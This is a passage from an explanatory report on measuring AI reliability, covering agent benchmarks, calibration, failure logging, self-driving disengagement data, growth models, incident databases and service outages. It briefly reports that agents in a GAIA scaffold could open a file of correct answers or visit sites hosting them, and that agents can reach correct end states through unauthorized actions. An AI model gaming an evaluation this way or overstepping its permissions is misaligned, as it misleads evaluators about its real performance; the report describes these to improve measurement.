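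The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although both are more accurate.

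Whether the overall gain in reliability is small depends on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has 71.1% and 0.84. Accuracy rose far more, but it had more room to rise, because even a very poor agent scores near 0.7 for reliability. The distance to a perfect score fell by about half for reliability and by about two thirds for accuracy. By that measure, reliability still lags, but by much less than the slopes of the two curves suggest. The lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence of slow improvement, since it compares reliability scores with each other.

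### Rewording and faults

Eight of the 15 agents have a fault score of 1.00, while the rewording scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent that scores 0.76 loses about a quarter of its successes when the task is reworded. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than changes in wording. For several models, rewording reduced success more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Their explanation is that an airline request allows few sensible actions however the customer words it, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a different web search.

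A near-perfect score on the fault test is weak evidence that agents recover well from faults, because agents see few errors and most of those are obvious. The test injects faults into 20% of tool calls, but in the published code, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or 2.1%. An agent that makes ten tool calls has a 19% chance of seeing at least one error, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached it. Nine in ten of the faults are obvious, such as timeouts and refused connections. The rest are incomplete, garbled or empty replies, which an agent could mistake for real data.

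*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents repeatedly at several levels of rewording and several fault rates. This can show the rewording level or fault rate at which an agent starts to fail, which testing at a single mild setting cannot.

The paraphrases can change a question's content as well as its wording. One sample GAIA question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. GPT-4o's paraphrase reads, in part, "the eiffel tower is in france right? whats the population of paris". This version is easier because it gives away two of the steps, and a paraphrase that left out a detail would be harder. Some of the measured sensitivity to wording may therefore be a response to changed content.

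### Better calibration, or just better agents

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved most clearly in Claude models. But an agent's calibration score can rise without the agent getting better at judging itself. An agent that reports 100% confidence on every task has a calibration error equal to its failure rate, so its calibration score equals its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, its calibration score rises from 0.30 to 0.80.

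The most accurate of the 15 agents scores much like an agent that always claims certainty. It has an accuracy of 80.0%, a calibration score of 0.80, a Brier-based score of 0.81 and an AUROC of 0.54. At the same accuracy, always claiming certainty would give scores of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50. Other agents are better calibrated. GPT-5.5, for example, has a calibration score of 0.89 with an accuracy of 71.1%, well above what it would get by always claiming certainty. On τ-bench, though, all the agents were overconfident. For most of them, skipping the tasks on which the agent reported the least confidence was no better than skipping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

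### Grading errors in τ-bench

A wrong answer key also distorts calibration scores, because an agent that solves the task and says so is scored as overconfident. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the full set lists wrong answer keys, contradictory airline policies and ambiguous task descriptions among the faults.

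Removing the flawed tasks can have a large effect on an agent's scores. In an earlier round of results, Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's o1 lists an accuracy of 49.6% on all 50 tasks and 72.3% on the 26 left after the removal. If both figures come from the same runs, o1 got about 25% on the 24 flawed tasks. Its predictability score rose from 0.64 to 0.75, while its robustness score barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93. Predictability and safety improved for almost all the agents, but consistency and robustness did not. That makes sense for outcome consistency, because a wrong answer key can make an agent fail a task every time, which earns the maximum consistency score.

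When the researchers audited their scaffold for GAIA, they found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers or visit websites that host them. An agent that looks up its answers will usually appear both accurate and consistent. The researchers closed these routes before the final results. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* records that the same group had already removed a τ-bench agent from another leaderboard in December 2025, because the agent's file of worked examples contained test tasks.

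Even after these repairs, 26 tasks is a small sample. As an estimate for airline requests in general, an accuracy of 60% on 26 tasks has a margin of error of roughly 19 percentage points either way, and repeating the same tasks does not enlarge the sample. Two benchmarks also cover little of what agents do. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, so adding a third benchmark could easily change the overall result.

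### What the overall score rewards

The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and consistency has three equally weighted parts, so outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the score. The fault and environment tests together make up two ninths, although most agents score close to 1 on them. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, ranks seventh of 15 overall, helped by a robustness of 0.99. A buyer who cares mainly about treating customers equally would rank it last. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter to them and to change the weights.

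The overall score leaves out safety because an average could hide rare disasters. As a result, an agent that is too unsafe to use can still get a decent overall score. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, as judged by GPT-4o, but its overall reliability there is 0.70. GPT-5.2 broke at least one rule in 5% of runs and has an overall reliability of 0.81. Anyone who uses the overall score therefore needs a separate minimum for safety.

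The safety score also averages away rare disasters, even though it was kept separate to avoid that. It equals 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity), where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that does low-severity harm in 4% of tasks and one that does high-severity harm in 1% both score 0.99. The foundry would much rather have an agent that sometimes credits a customer a few pounds too much than one that occasionally cancels the wrong customer's order.

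Using a language model as the judge adds more uncertainty. GPT-5.2's 5% rate is four runs out of 78, so one wrong verdict would change it by a quarter of its value. Under its instructions, the judge should also score the severity of exposed personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10 and call that "high", but the conversion to weights treats scores from just above 5.5 up to 8 as medium. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the judge has its own reliability problems and list human-validated safety metrics as future work.

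### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that succeeds on every task is consistent, but they give three reasons not to rely on greater capability alone. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do.

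The objection applies well before average success reaches 100%. If average success is a, outcome consistency must be at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. High accuracy therefore forces consistency up, so the metric isn't fully independent of capability, although the paper intends it to be. The tracker's results fit this, as the four most accurate agents also have the four highest outcome consistencies, from 0.81 to 0.87. The point about harder benchmarks is weaker too, because the foundry's complaints don't become harder when researchers write harder tests.

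Repeated use is a better reason to measure consistency separately. At 99% average success, an agent like A has a 99% chance of handling all of 100 identical complaints correctly, while an agent like B has a 37% chance (0.99^100). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) likewise treats average accuracy as a measure of capability, not of the probability of performing correctly across repeated demands. It also counts correct answers reached through invalid reasoning as failures. Accuracy on one fixed wording doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on other wordings, so a higher benchmark score doesn't rule out the losses seen in the paraphrase tests.

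How much inconsistency is acceptable depends on whether a person checks the output before it is used. If the foundry's agent only drafts replies and a clerk checks each one, a 10% failure rate means some extra work for the clerk. Without the clerk, one complaint in ten ends with the wrong decision. The foundry could at least learn which complaints not to give agent A.

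## What makes failure data good enough to estimate reliability

Testers use test sets, noise tests and repeated runs to produce failures under conditions they choose. Once a component is in use, failures occur in ordinary operation. Its operators can then estimate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the amount of use, but the estimate depends on how well both were recorded.

### One failure, seven entries

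Suppose the foundry, whose numbers are again invented, learns that its classifier released a cracked casting. A usable record would look like this:

| Entry | For this casting | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a failure | release of a casting with a crack over 2 mm | two plants count different things under one name |
| Time | photographed 3 March, crack reported 20 May | a sudden cluster looks like a steady rate |
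| Severity | dangerous, but found before anyone fitted the part | needless holds swamp missed cracks |
| Version | model 14, pipeline 9, threshold 0.30 | the average over several versions describes none of them |
| Operating conditions | night shift, left lamp at 60%, mould 5 | nobody knows what rate to expect on another line |
| Cause | crack lay outside the cropped area | the foundry repairs the wrong part |
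| Exposure | 104,000 castings with this version so far | the count can't become a rate |

If failure data omits severity, a more dangerous classifier can look like an improvement. The classifier makes 500 errors in 10,000 castings, of which 495 are needless holds and 5 are missed defects. If the foundry raises the threshold and gets 300 needless holds and 12 missed defects, total errors fall by 38% while missed defects more than double.

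Without version numbers, failures from different models get pooled, which makes forecasts inaccurate. If model 13 missed 50 defective castings in 100,000 and model 14, now in use, missed 60 in 300,000, the pooled rate is 27.5 per 100,000, but model 14's rate is only 20 per 100,000. The version entry has to identify the pipeline as well as the model.

The cause is often a guess at first, so the foundry should keep the photograph. Retraining won't help if the lens is greasy.

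Deciding what counts as one failure is also hard. Pan and colleagues describe a simulator study in which researchers injected errors into a self-driving car's object detection and localization. Errors in one module triggered errors in others, and statistical models that treated the modules as independent fitted the data worse than models that did not. A log with one line per error would therefore count a single fault several times.

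Pan and colleagues want logs for language-model agents to include the information retrieved, the tools used, changes to memory, permission checks and human interventions. An agent can reach the right final state through an unauthorized action, which would look like a success in a log of final states alone. They suggest measuring exposure in task-hours or tool calls.

### Failures that nobody notices

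The inspector sees every needless hold within the hour, but the foundry learns of a missed defect only if a customer finds it, perhaps months later. Its failure record is therefore less complete for missed defects than for needless holds, even though missed defects matter more.

If the foundry makes 100,000 castings a month, it releases about 50 defective ones. Suppose customers report 10 of these in the month of production, report 10 more in each of the next two months, and never report the rest. At the end of June, the record shows 30 failures for April's castings, 20 for May's and 10 for June's. The plant manager sees failures fall by two thirds from April to June, although nothing has improved. She can avoid this mistake by comparing months at the same age, for example June's castings at the end of June with May's at the end of May.

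The foundry never records the other 20. To estimate their number, it would have to examine released castings chosen at random. A sample of 10,000 should contain about five defective ones, but even a count of five would leave a 95% interval from about 2 to 12. The bench has room for only ten more castings in every 10,000 produced, so the sample would take more than eight years without extra inspectors.

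Sometimes there is no right answer to check the model's output against. If a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. When there is an answer, it can be wrong in the same ways as a label in a test set.

### Counts, rates and under-reporting

Two couriers use similar components to read addresses on parcels (the numbers are invented). The large courier records 40 misrouted parcels in 2 million, and the small one records 25 in 500,000. The large courier has more failures, but dividing by exposure gives it 2 failures per 100,000 parcels, compared with 5 for the small courier. By that measure, its component looks two and a half times better.

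The large courier records only half of its misrouted parcels, while the small one records 90%. The corrected number of failures is 40 / 0.5 = 80 for the large courier and 25 / 0.9 ≈ 28 for the small one, so the corrected rates are 4 and about 5.6 per 100,000 parcels.

In general,

true rate = recorded failures / (share recorded × exposure).

After the correction, there is little evidence that the two rates differ. The 95% interval for their ratio runs from about 1.5 to 4.1 before the correction, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference, but from 0.84 to 2.3 afterwards, which includes equal rates. The corrected interval assumes that both recording shares are known exactly. If the large courier records less than 36% of its failures, its component is the worse one.

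A courier that records complaints carefully will look less reliable than one that loses them. The only way to learn the share of failures that get recorded is to check some cases independently, for example by following a random sample of parcels to the door.

### 479 disengagements in California

Few companies publish both their failures and their exposure, but California used to require this of self-driving car developers. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) runs a testing programme in which a test driver sits behind the wheel. Companies in the programme had to report each car's monthly mileage and every disengagement, meaning every exit from autonomous mode. From December 2017, the reports gave exact dates instead of monthly totals.

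In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), Hong, Min and colleagues analysed four companies' reports through November 2019. Pan and colleagues, who include Hong, have reanalysed the same 479 events. The intervals in the table follow from the standard errors they published.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month | 95% interval |
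|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo has the most disengagements and the lowest rate, which is the couriers' reversal in real data.

To look for improvement, Pan and colleagues add up each company's disengagements by month. They assume that the count in month t follows a Poisson distribution with the mean

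expected count = x × exp(α + βt),

where x is the number of miles driven that month. Twice the miles means twice the expected disengagements. The number α sets the initial rate, and β sets its monthly change. If β is below zero, the rate is falling.

The Poisson distribution describes events that happen independently at a given rate, and its variance equals its mean. Waymo averaged 9.3 disengagements a month, so under this distribution a typical month should differ from the expected count by √9.3, or about 3. Pan and colleagues check this with a dispersion factor φ. For each month, they square the difference between the actual and expected counts and divide by the expected count. They then add up the results and divide by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, φ should be close to 1. Waymo's φ is 2.03, which means its typical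 month was off by about 4.4. With 24 months of data, chance alone would push φ above 1.7 only about one time in forty.

When monthly counts vary this much for other reasons, a run of low counts near the end is weaker evidence of a trend. The standard error of β must be multiplied by √φ, which raises Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. Waymo's estimated β of −0.021 is 1.9 standard errors below zero by the plain Poisson calculation and 1.3 after the correction. If the true rate were flat, a slope at least this steep in either direction would turn up about one time in 18 by the plain calculation and one time in five after the correction. The plain result already falls just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and the corrected result gives little evidence of a trend.

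Waymo may still have improved. The estimate amounts to a 38% fall over the two years, with an interval from a 70% fall to a 27% rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course is to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

Hong and colleagues had concluded from the same events that Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.05. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different curves the two studies fitted. The standard curve that fitted Waymo best in Hong and colleagues' study can rise and then fall, and its published parameters give a rate that rises from 0.076 to 0.094 in the first eight months and then drops to 0.056. Pan and colleagues' curve allows only a constant percentage change each month, so it averages the rise with the fall. But the published parameters are uncertain enough to be consistent with a steady decline too, and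 a more flexible curve fitted Waymo's data much better than any standard one, which suggests that the rate did go up and down from month to month.

The data aren't enough to establish what caused those ups and downs. Pan and colleagues mention changes in the fleet and in the mix of routes as possible reasons, but their correction only widens the interval and doesn't distinguish between them. Pony AI's steep improvement is less certain than its interval suggests, because in roughly the first 200 days all its disengagements came from two cars that had driven very little.

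Hong and colleagues also point out that the reports omit the car's speed and the type of road. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents. Records that combine freeway and city miles would be of little use in such a decision.

### Why a disengagement is not a crash

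A disengagement begins when the car warns the driver or the driver decides to take over, and usually no collision has occurred. Hong and colleagues used disengagements as a proxy for unsafe driving partly because responsibility for a collision is hard to determine.

Disengagement counts include cases where a nervous driver took over although the car would have coped, and miss cases where an inattentive driver let the car run a red light. A company could halve its disengagement rate by telling its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would make its cars look more reliable but its tests more dangerous. Pan and colleagues warn against adding collisions and disengagements together without an explicit model of severity, since collisions are much rarer and much worse.

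California has since dropped the requirement to report all disengagements. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules explains that these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must also report immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

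The narrower definition should remove much of the noise. It also relies more on the companies' judgement, since they have to decide which takeovers followed from a system failure. Commenters on the draft rules had asked for the new metric. Joining the old series to the new one would be misleading, because the counts will probably drop sharply where the definition changes, regardless of how the cars perform.

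### Reliability growth models

Testers of ordinary software expect failures to become rarer during testing, because programmers repair each bug they find. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the dates of past failures and extends it to forecast future ones. One of the standard models that Hong and colleagues used, named after Musa and Okumoto, gives the expected number of failures by time t as

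(1/θ₁) × ln(1 + θ₁θ₂t),

where θ₂ is the initial failure rate. In this model, every failure found and repaired multiplies the rate by the same factor, e^(−θ₁).

The foundry's other program reads a gauge and holds back castings with the wrong bore. If it starts with 5 failures per 10,000 castings and each repair cuts the rate by 10%, the model forecasts a rate of 1 per 10,000 after about 15 repairs and 76,000 castings. A manager can use this forecast to decide how long to keep testing.

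Under this formula, the rate can fall or stay level, but it cannot rise. Hong and colleagues fitted it to Zoox's data and got a flat line at about 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, but data from a company whose cars were getting worse would also have produced a flat line.

Other growth models assume a fixed stock of faults. If there are ω faults and each round of testing finds a remaining fault with probability h, the expected number found after t rounds is

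ω × (1 − (1 − h)^t).

With 100 faults and h at 10%, testers should find 65 in ten rounds and have 35 left. The assumption is reasonable for the gauge program, which has a finite number of faulty lines, but doubtful for a classifier. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) notes that some errors of AI models are irreducible and that performance depends heavily on a changing environment. It mentions a model that adds a constant failure rate to a falling one. If 2 of the foundry's 5 missed defects per 10,000 castings are cracks too fine for the camera, the rate can't fall below 2 without a better camera. A curve that lacks the constant rate, fitted to the first few months, might well forecast 1.

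A change in the environment can also cancel the improvement from a successful repair. If a new alloy raises the failure rate while the version stays the same, an engineer who looks only at the dates of failures and repairs will blame the last repair.

### When the repair is retraining

Correcting one line of the gauge program leaves the other lines unchanged, but retraining a network can change every parameter and so break behavior that worked. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" after repair because developers intend each release to outperform the one before it, but that intention is not evidence that the new release does.

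Suppose the retrained classifier catches 4 of the 5 defective castings that the old one missed, but releases 3 that the old one caught. The drop from 5 misses to 4 is weak evidence of reliability growth, because the two versions differ on only seven defective castings. If they were equally good at catching defects, the new one would do better on at least four of those seven half the time. And if the five castings that the old one missed were among the new training pictures, catching them is very little evidence that the new one will catch others.

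Failure counts from the line can't easily show whether retraining helped either. To detect a drop from 5 to 4 missed defects per 10,000 castings with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, the foundry would need about 700,000 castings before the change and as many after it, which takes seven months each. If it retrains every month, it will have replaced the component several times before it can judge the first retraining. Running both versions on the same fresh, labelled castings takes far fewer pictures, because it removes the variation between one set of castings and another.

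A growth model may still describe the average trend over many retrainings. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, present data from such an experiment:

1. The experimenters trained an image classifier on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs until it reached a preset accuracy, for example 70%.
2. They attacked it with altered versions of the remaining 10,000, using projected gradient descent and a simpler one-step method.
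3. They mixed clean and altered pictures and counted the misclassifications.
4. They retrained the classifier on the mixture and repeated the attack, for example 30 times.

Pan and colleagues then fitted a growth model in which the chance of finding a fault also depends on recorded conditions such as the size of the changes. They report that the model fit the failure counts better when it included the strength and mix of the attacks and the learning rate of the retraining. They also report that accuracy can fall and recover, so a single retraining can lower it even when the longer trend is upward. The model still counts each fault once and treats it as gone, although retraining doesn't guarantee that it is.

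Pan and colleagues recommend treating every retraining as a repair, giving the retrained model its own version number, testing it, and comparing failures per unit of exposure before and after. They would apply the same rule to systems that modify themselves. The rule is sound, but the field comparison will usually come too late to be the only check when failures are as rare as they were at the foundry.

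### Public records of AI failures

Engineers without data of their own can turn to public collections, which differ in how much they reveal about exposure.

| Source | Who reports | What is left out | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | mainly journalists, through news reports | whatever never reached the news | unknown |
| Crash reports to the US road-safety regulator | manufacturers and operators named in a federal order | minor crashes, and crashes the maker never hears of | companies need not report it |
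| California disengagement reports, 2017–2019 | the companies testing the cars | speed, road type, hazards without a takeover | monthly miles per car |
| Laboratory datasets, such as the one from the attack-and-retrain experiment | researchers | conditions the experimenters didn't create | known exactly |

The AI Incident Database held 878 incidents when Zheng and colleagues described it in early 2025. In *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software*, Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) cite Stanford's AI Index, which reported 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023. They take the rise as a sign that the consequences of AI failures and misuse are growing. They may be right, but if the use of AI doubled in that year, the number of incidents per use fell by 22%. The count also rises when journalists take more interest in AI, and it includes misuse as well as failures.

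This database is useful for learning how systems fail, but Zheng and colleagues state that nobody can infer the probability of an incident from it, since the number of deployed systems is unknown and many incidents go unreported. An earlier team read the 126 entries up to October 2021 and classed 72 as reliability problems, 29 of which (40%) involved deaths or injuries. That share overstates how severe failures typically are, because a death usually makes the news and a chatbot's wrong answer rarely does.

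Crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) are less haphazard, because since 2021 a standing order has required the manufacturers and operators it names to file them. Espeland (2026), who works at NHTSA, counts 1,493 unique crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system was engaged within the 30 seconds before impact. She notes in her slides that the agency is making no safety claims.

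In its summary of crashes involving automated driving, NHTSA explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. One crash could also produce several reports, from the carmaker, the software developer and the operator, so the agency calls the total number of reports "not a meaningful safety metric". Its online charts, updated with data through 15 May 2026, still carry a warning about duplicates.

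The reporting rules have also changed. According to a May 2026 NHTSA notice, the revised order sets a minimum amount of property damage for reporting less severe crashes that involve automated driving, and mostly ends the requirement that several companies report the same crash. Both changes reduce the number of reports even if just as many crashes happen. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they had no crashes, so a missing report may now mean that a company had no crashes, didn't operate its cars, or forgot to file.

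Driver-assistance systems in private cars have the same problem as the couriers. NHTSA warns that many of these cars record little about a crash and that some can't send the data to the manufacturer, which may then hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. A maker whose cars report every crash automatically will look worse than one whose cars report nothing. In a comment to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles and asks for standardized reporting of miles travelled. This would supply the missing exposure data, but some crashes would still go unreported.

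Laboratory datasets have the opposite weakness. In the attack-and-retrain experiment, the researchers know exactly how many pictures the classifier received and which ones it got wrong. But the attacks could change pixel values by as much as the full range from black to white, which doesn't happen with a camera on a conveyor. Zheng and colleagues compare such attacks to accelerated life tests, in which engineers run a product hot to make it fail sooner. For temperature, an established formula, the Arrhenius equation, helps to convert failures at high temperature into a lifetime at room temperature. Adversarial noise has no such formula, so a failure rate under attack can't be converted into a failure rate on the foundry's line.

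## How resilience to faults, outages and disasters is measured

A failure record lists individual wrong outputs, but a flood or a cut power cable can stop a component from producing any output. A disaster can also change the conditions a model works in, so that it still answers every request but is wrong far more often. For example, a flood in the foundry's server room would stop the classifier, and ordinary uptime figures would include that outage. A flood at the usual metal supplier could force the foundry to melt scrap with other impurities. The classifier would then keep running on castings that look unlike its training pictures, and uptime figures would not show the extra errors.

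### Availability and recovery

Five quantities describe interruptions of service:

- Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time that a service works between the end of one repair and the next failure.
- Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the service works again.
- Availability is the share of time that the service works: MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).
- The recovery time objective is the longest interruption that the user is prepared to accept.
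- The recovery point objective is the largest loss of recent data that the user is prepared to accept, expressed as a period of time.

The two objectives are targets, so a team has to test whether it can meet them. If the foundry copies its inspector's labels to another site at midnight and the server burns at 5 p.m., the foundry loses 17 hours of labels. To meet a recovery point objective of one hour, it would have to copy the labels every hour.

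The foundry's complaints agent (numbers again invented) relies on a language-model service that works for 500 hours between failures and takes 2 hours to repair. The service's availability is 500 / 502, or 99.6%, which means about 35 hours of downtime a year. The agent also needs the customer database and a network connection. If each has the same availability and they fail independently, all three work at the same time for 0.996³, or 98.8%, of the year, and the agent is unavailable for the other 104 hours.

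A service that fails for 12 minutes every 50 hours also has an availability of 99.6%. Customers with complaints would hardly notice such short gaps. The casting line would stop ten times as often, because its gate needs an answer within 200 milliseconds.

### Spare services and shared causes

If the agent can switch instantly to a second language-model service with the same figures, it has no model only when both are down. If the services fail independently, both are down 0.004 × 0.004 of the time. Availability rises to 99.998%, and yearly downtime falls to about 8 minutes. But if a tenth of each service's downtime has a shared cause, both are down at least 0.04% of the time. Availability is then about 99.96%, with 3.6 hours of downtime a year, nearly all of it from the shared cause.

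Real services vary widely in how much downtime they share. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the outages that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted on their status pages up to August 2024. Anthropic's chatbot Claude had outages on 29 days, and on 24 of these the company's API, through which other software uses its models, had one too, so switching between the two would rarely have helped. The APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic had outages on the same day only once, compared with about two days expected by chance. ChatGPT and Claude both had outages on seven days, compared with about three expected by chance. Part of that excess may be because both fail mostly on weekdays. Two outages on the same day also need not overlap in time.

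A failure at one supplier can disrupt competing services at the same time. Exame's *Claude fora do ar* (2025) reports that on 18 November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, disrupted both Claude and ChatGPT. The failure also took down Downdetector, the site where people check whether other sites are down.

Spare copies of the same model protect against server failure but not against wrong answers, since two copies of the foundry's classifier will pass the same cracked castings. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying the members' individual reliability figures does not give the reliability of the group.

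### What counts as downtime

A service's measured availability depends on how downtime is counted. In the data of Chu and colleagues, ChatGPT on average had an incident every 4.01 days, measured from start to start, and took 3.64 hours to resolve it. If the service had been completely down during every incident, its availability would have been 96.2%. But many incidents caused no outage, and the status page listed 5,185 minutes of outage in 565 days, which gives an availability of 99.4%. When an outage is partial, meaning that it affects relatively few users, OpenAI counts each minute as 0.3 minutes, which raises the figure to 99.7%. That is a fair average over all users, but affected users have no service for the whole outage.

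Some repairs also took far longer than the average. Half of ChatGPT's incidents took 1.3 hours or less, but 6% of OpenAI's took more than a day. A customer with a recovery time objective of four hours needs to know how often repairs take longer than that, which can't be determined from an MTTR. Incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, so a foundry in Germany would experience them mainly on its evening shift.

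The recorded start of an outage can also be too late. On 10 April 2024, users began reporting an unusual number of problems with ChatGPT at about 17:30, but OpenAI's timeline begins at 17:56, when its engineers started to investigate. They took 2.7 hours to find the cause, 10 minutes to release a fix and 7 minutes to confirm that it worked. The recorded time to resolve was three hours, although some users had waited nearly three and a half.

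Mishra and colleagues applied the same measures to 91 failures on OpenAI's status page from 1 May to 21 October 2024. They assigned 42 to code and software, 23 to computing, 14 to the model, 7 to data and 4 to human support. These published counts add up to 90, not 91. They found 17 failures in ChatGPT's software over 173 days, an MTBF of about 10 days. Including ChatGPT's computing and data failures raises the count to 27, or about one every six days, so the MTBF depends on how finely an analyst divides the system. Their table lists a failure rate of 9.8 per day for ChatGPT, which must be an error for 9.8 per 100 days. The table also rounds repair times to whole days, so it lists ChatGPT's MTTR as 0, which would give an availability of 100%.

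Mishra and colleagues also see a high early failure rate that then levels off, as with new machines, though they call this reading only suggestive. The reading is doubtful because the curve starts on the day they began counting, when ChatGPT had already been in public use since 2022.

Newer data are less favorable. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It lists 303 disruptions at Anthropic, totaling 838 hours, and 175 at OpenAI, totaling 887 hours, counting only those that mattered to developers and lasted between 1 and 24 hours. These totals are 5.4% and 5.7% of the period's 15,600 hours. Many disruptions may have left most requests working, so it doesn't follow that either service was 94% available. OpenAI's disruptions were rarer but longer, as in the earlier data of Chu and colleagues.

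Wu also measured how the outages affected people who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain. During OpenAI's outage hours, they released new programs at 68% of the usual rate (95% interval 48% to 94%), while programs already running traded as usual. A language-model outage therefore stops only the tasks that need the model at that moment. The drop in releases is less certain than the interval suggests, because outages had no clear effect in the hourly data when all providers were pooled.

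The model itself rarely causes interruptions. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) names infrastructure as the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. None of these four categories covers wrong answers from a service that is otherwise working normally.

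### Four sources of power

The data centre behind one of Google's London zones had two mains feeds, diesel generators and a standby supplier. It still lost power in October 2026, and Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, a collection of posts on recent outages, reconstructs the sequence:

1. On 14 October, a quarterly test of the generators revealed a problem with feed B. Engineers opened its circuit breaker to repair it and ran the site on feed A.
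2. Six days later, an underground cable on feed A failed, and batteries took over for a few minutes.
3. Two controllers should have started the generators. But they checked only the voltage on the feeds, and feed B still had voltage up to the open breaker, so neither controller acted.
4. The batteries ran down. Engineers tried to switch to the generators by hand, but the controllers refused the command.
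5. After 54 minutes, the engineers brought in the standby supply.

The second controller could not serve as a backup because it had the same logic as the first, another case of a shared cause. According to Google Cloud (2026), staff have since reconfigured the controllers to check the breaker as well. Traffic from the failed zone also overloaded neighbouring zones. Google Cloud lists 6 hours and 8 minutes of disruption for the region, apparently from the same event, so the time to repair was under an hour if measured by the return of power and over six hours if measured by the disruption to customers.

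Even a provider's own report can give two different durations for the same outage. Google Cloud (2026) traces a July outage in the Netherlands to a 3-millisecond voltage drop, which tripped a protective breaker and led to a cooling failure. The report says the interruption lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes, but the start and end times listed at the top are 12 hours and 28 minutes apart.

### Hardware that returns wrong results

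A processor can also keep running but produce wrong results. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a case at Facebook in which a faulty processor core computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. A program used the zero as a file's size and skipped the file without an error message.

These faults occur regularly in large training runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics processors, about one every three hours. It attributes six of them to silent data corruption, a count that includes only detected cases.

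Fault injection measures how much such errors matter. A tester runs the network on a set of inputs and records the outputs, flips one bit in a stored parameter or an intermediate result, runs the same inputs again, and compares. After thousands of repetitions, the tester knows what share of flips change nothing, crash the program, or silently produce a wrong answer. (The tests that injected faults into agents' tool calls imitated broken services, not broken arithmetic.)

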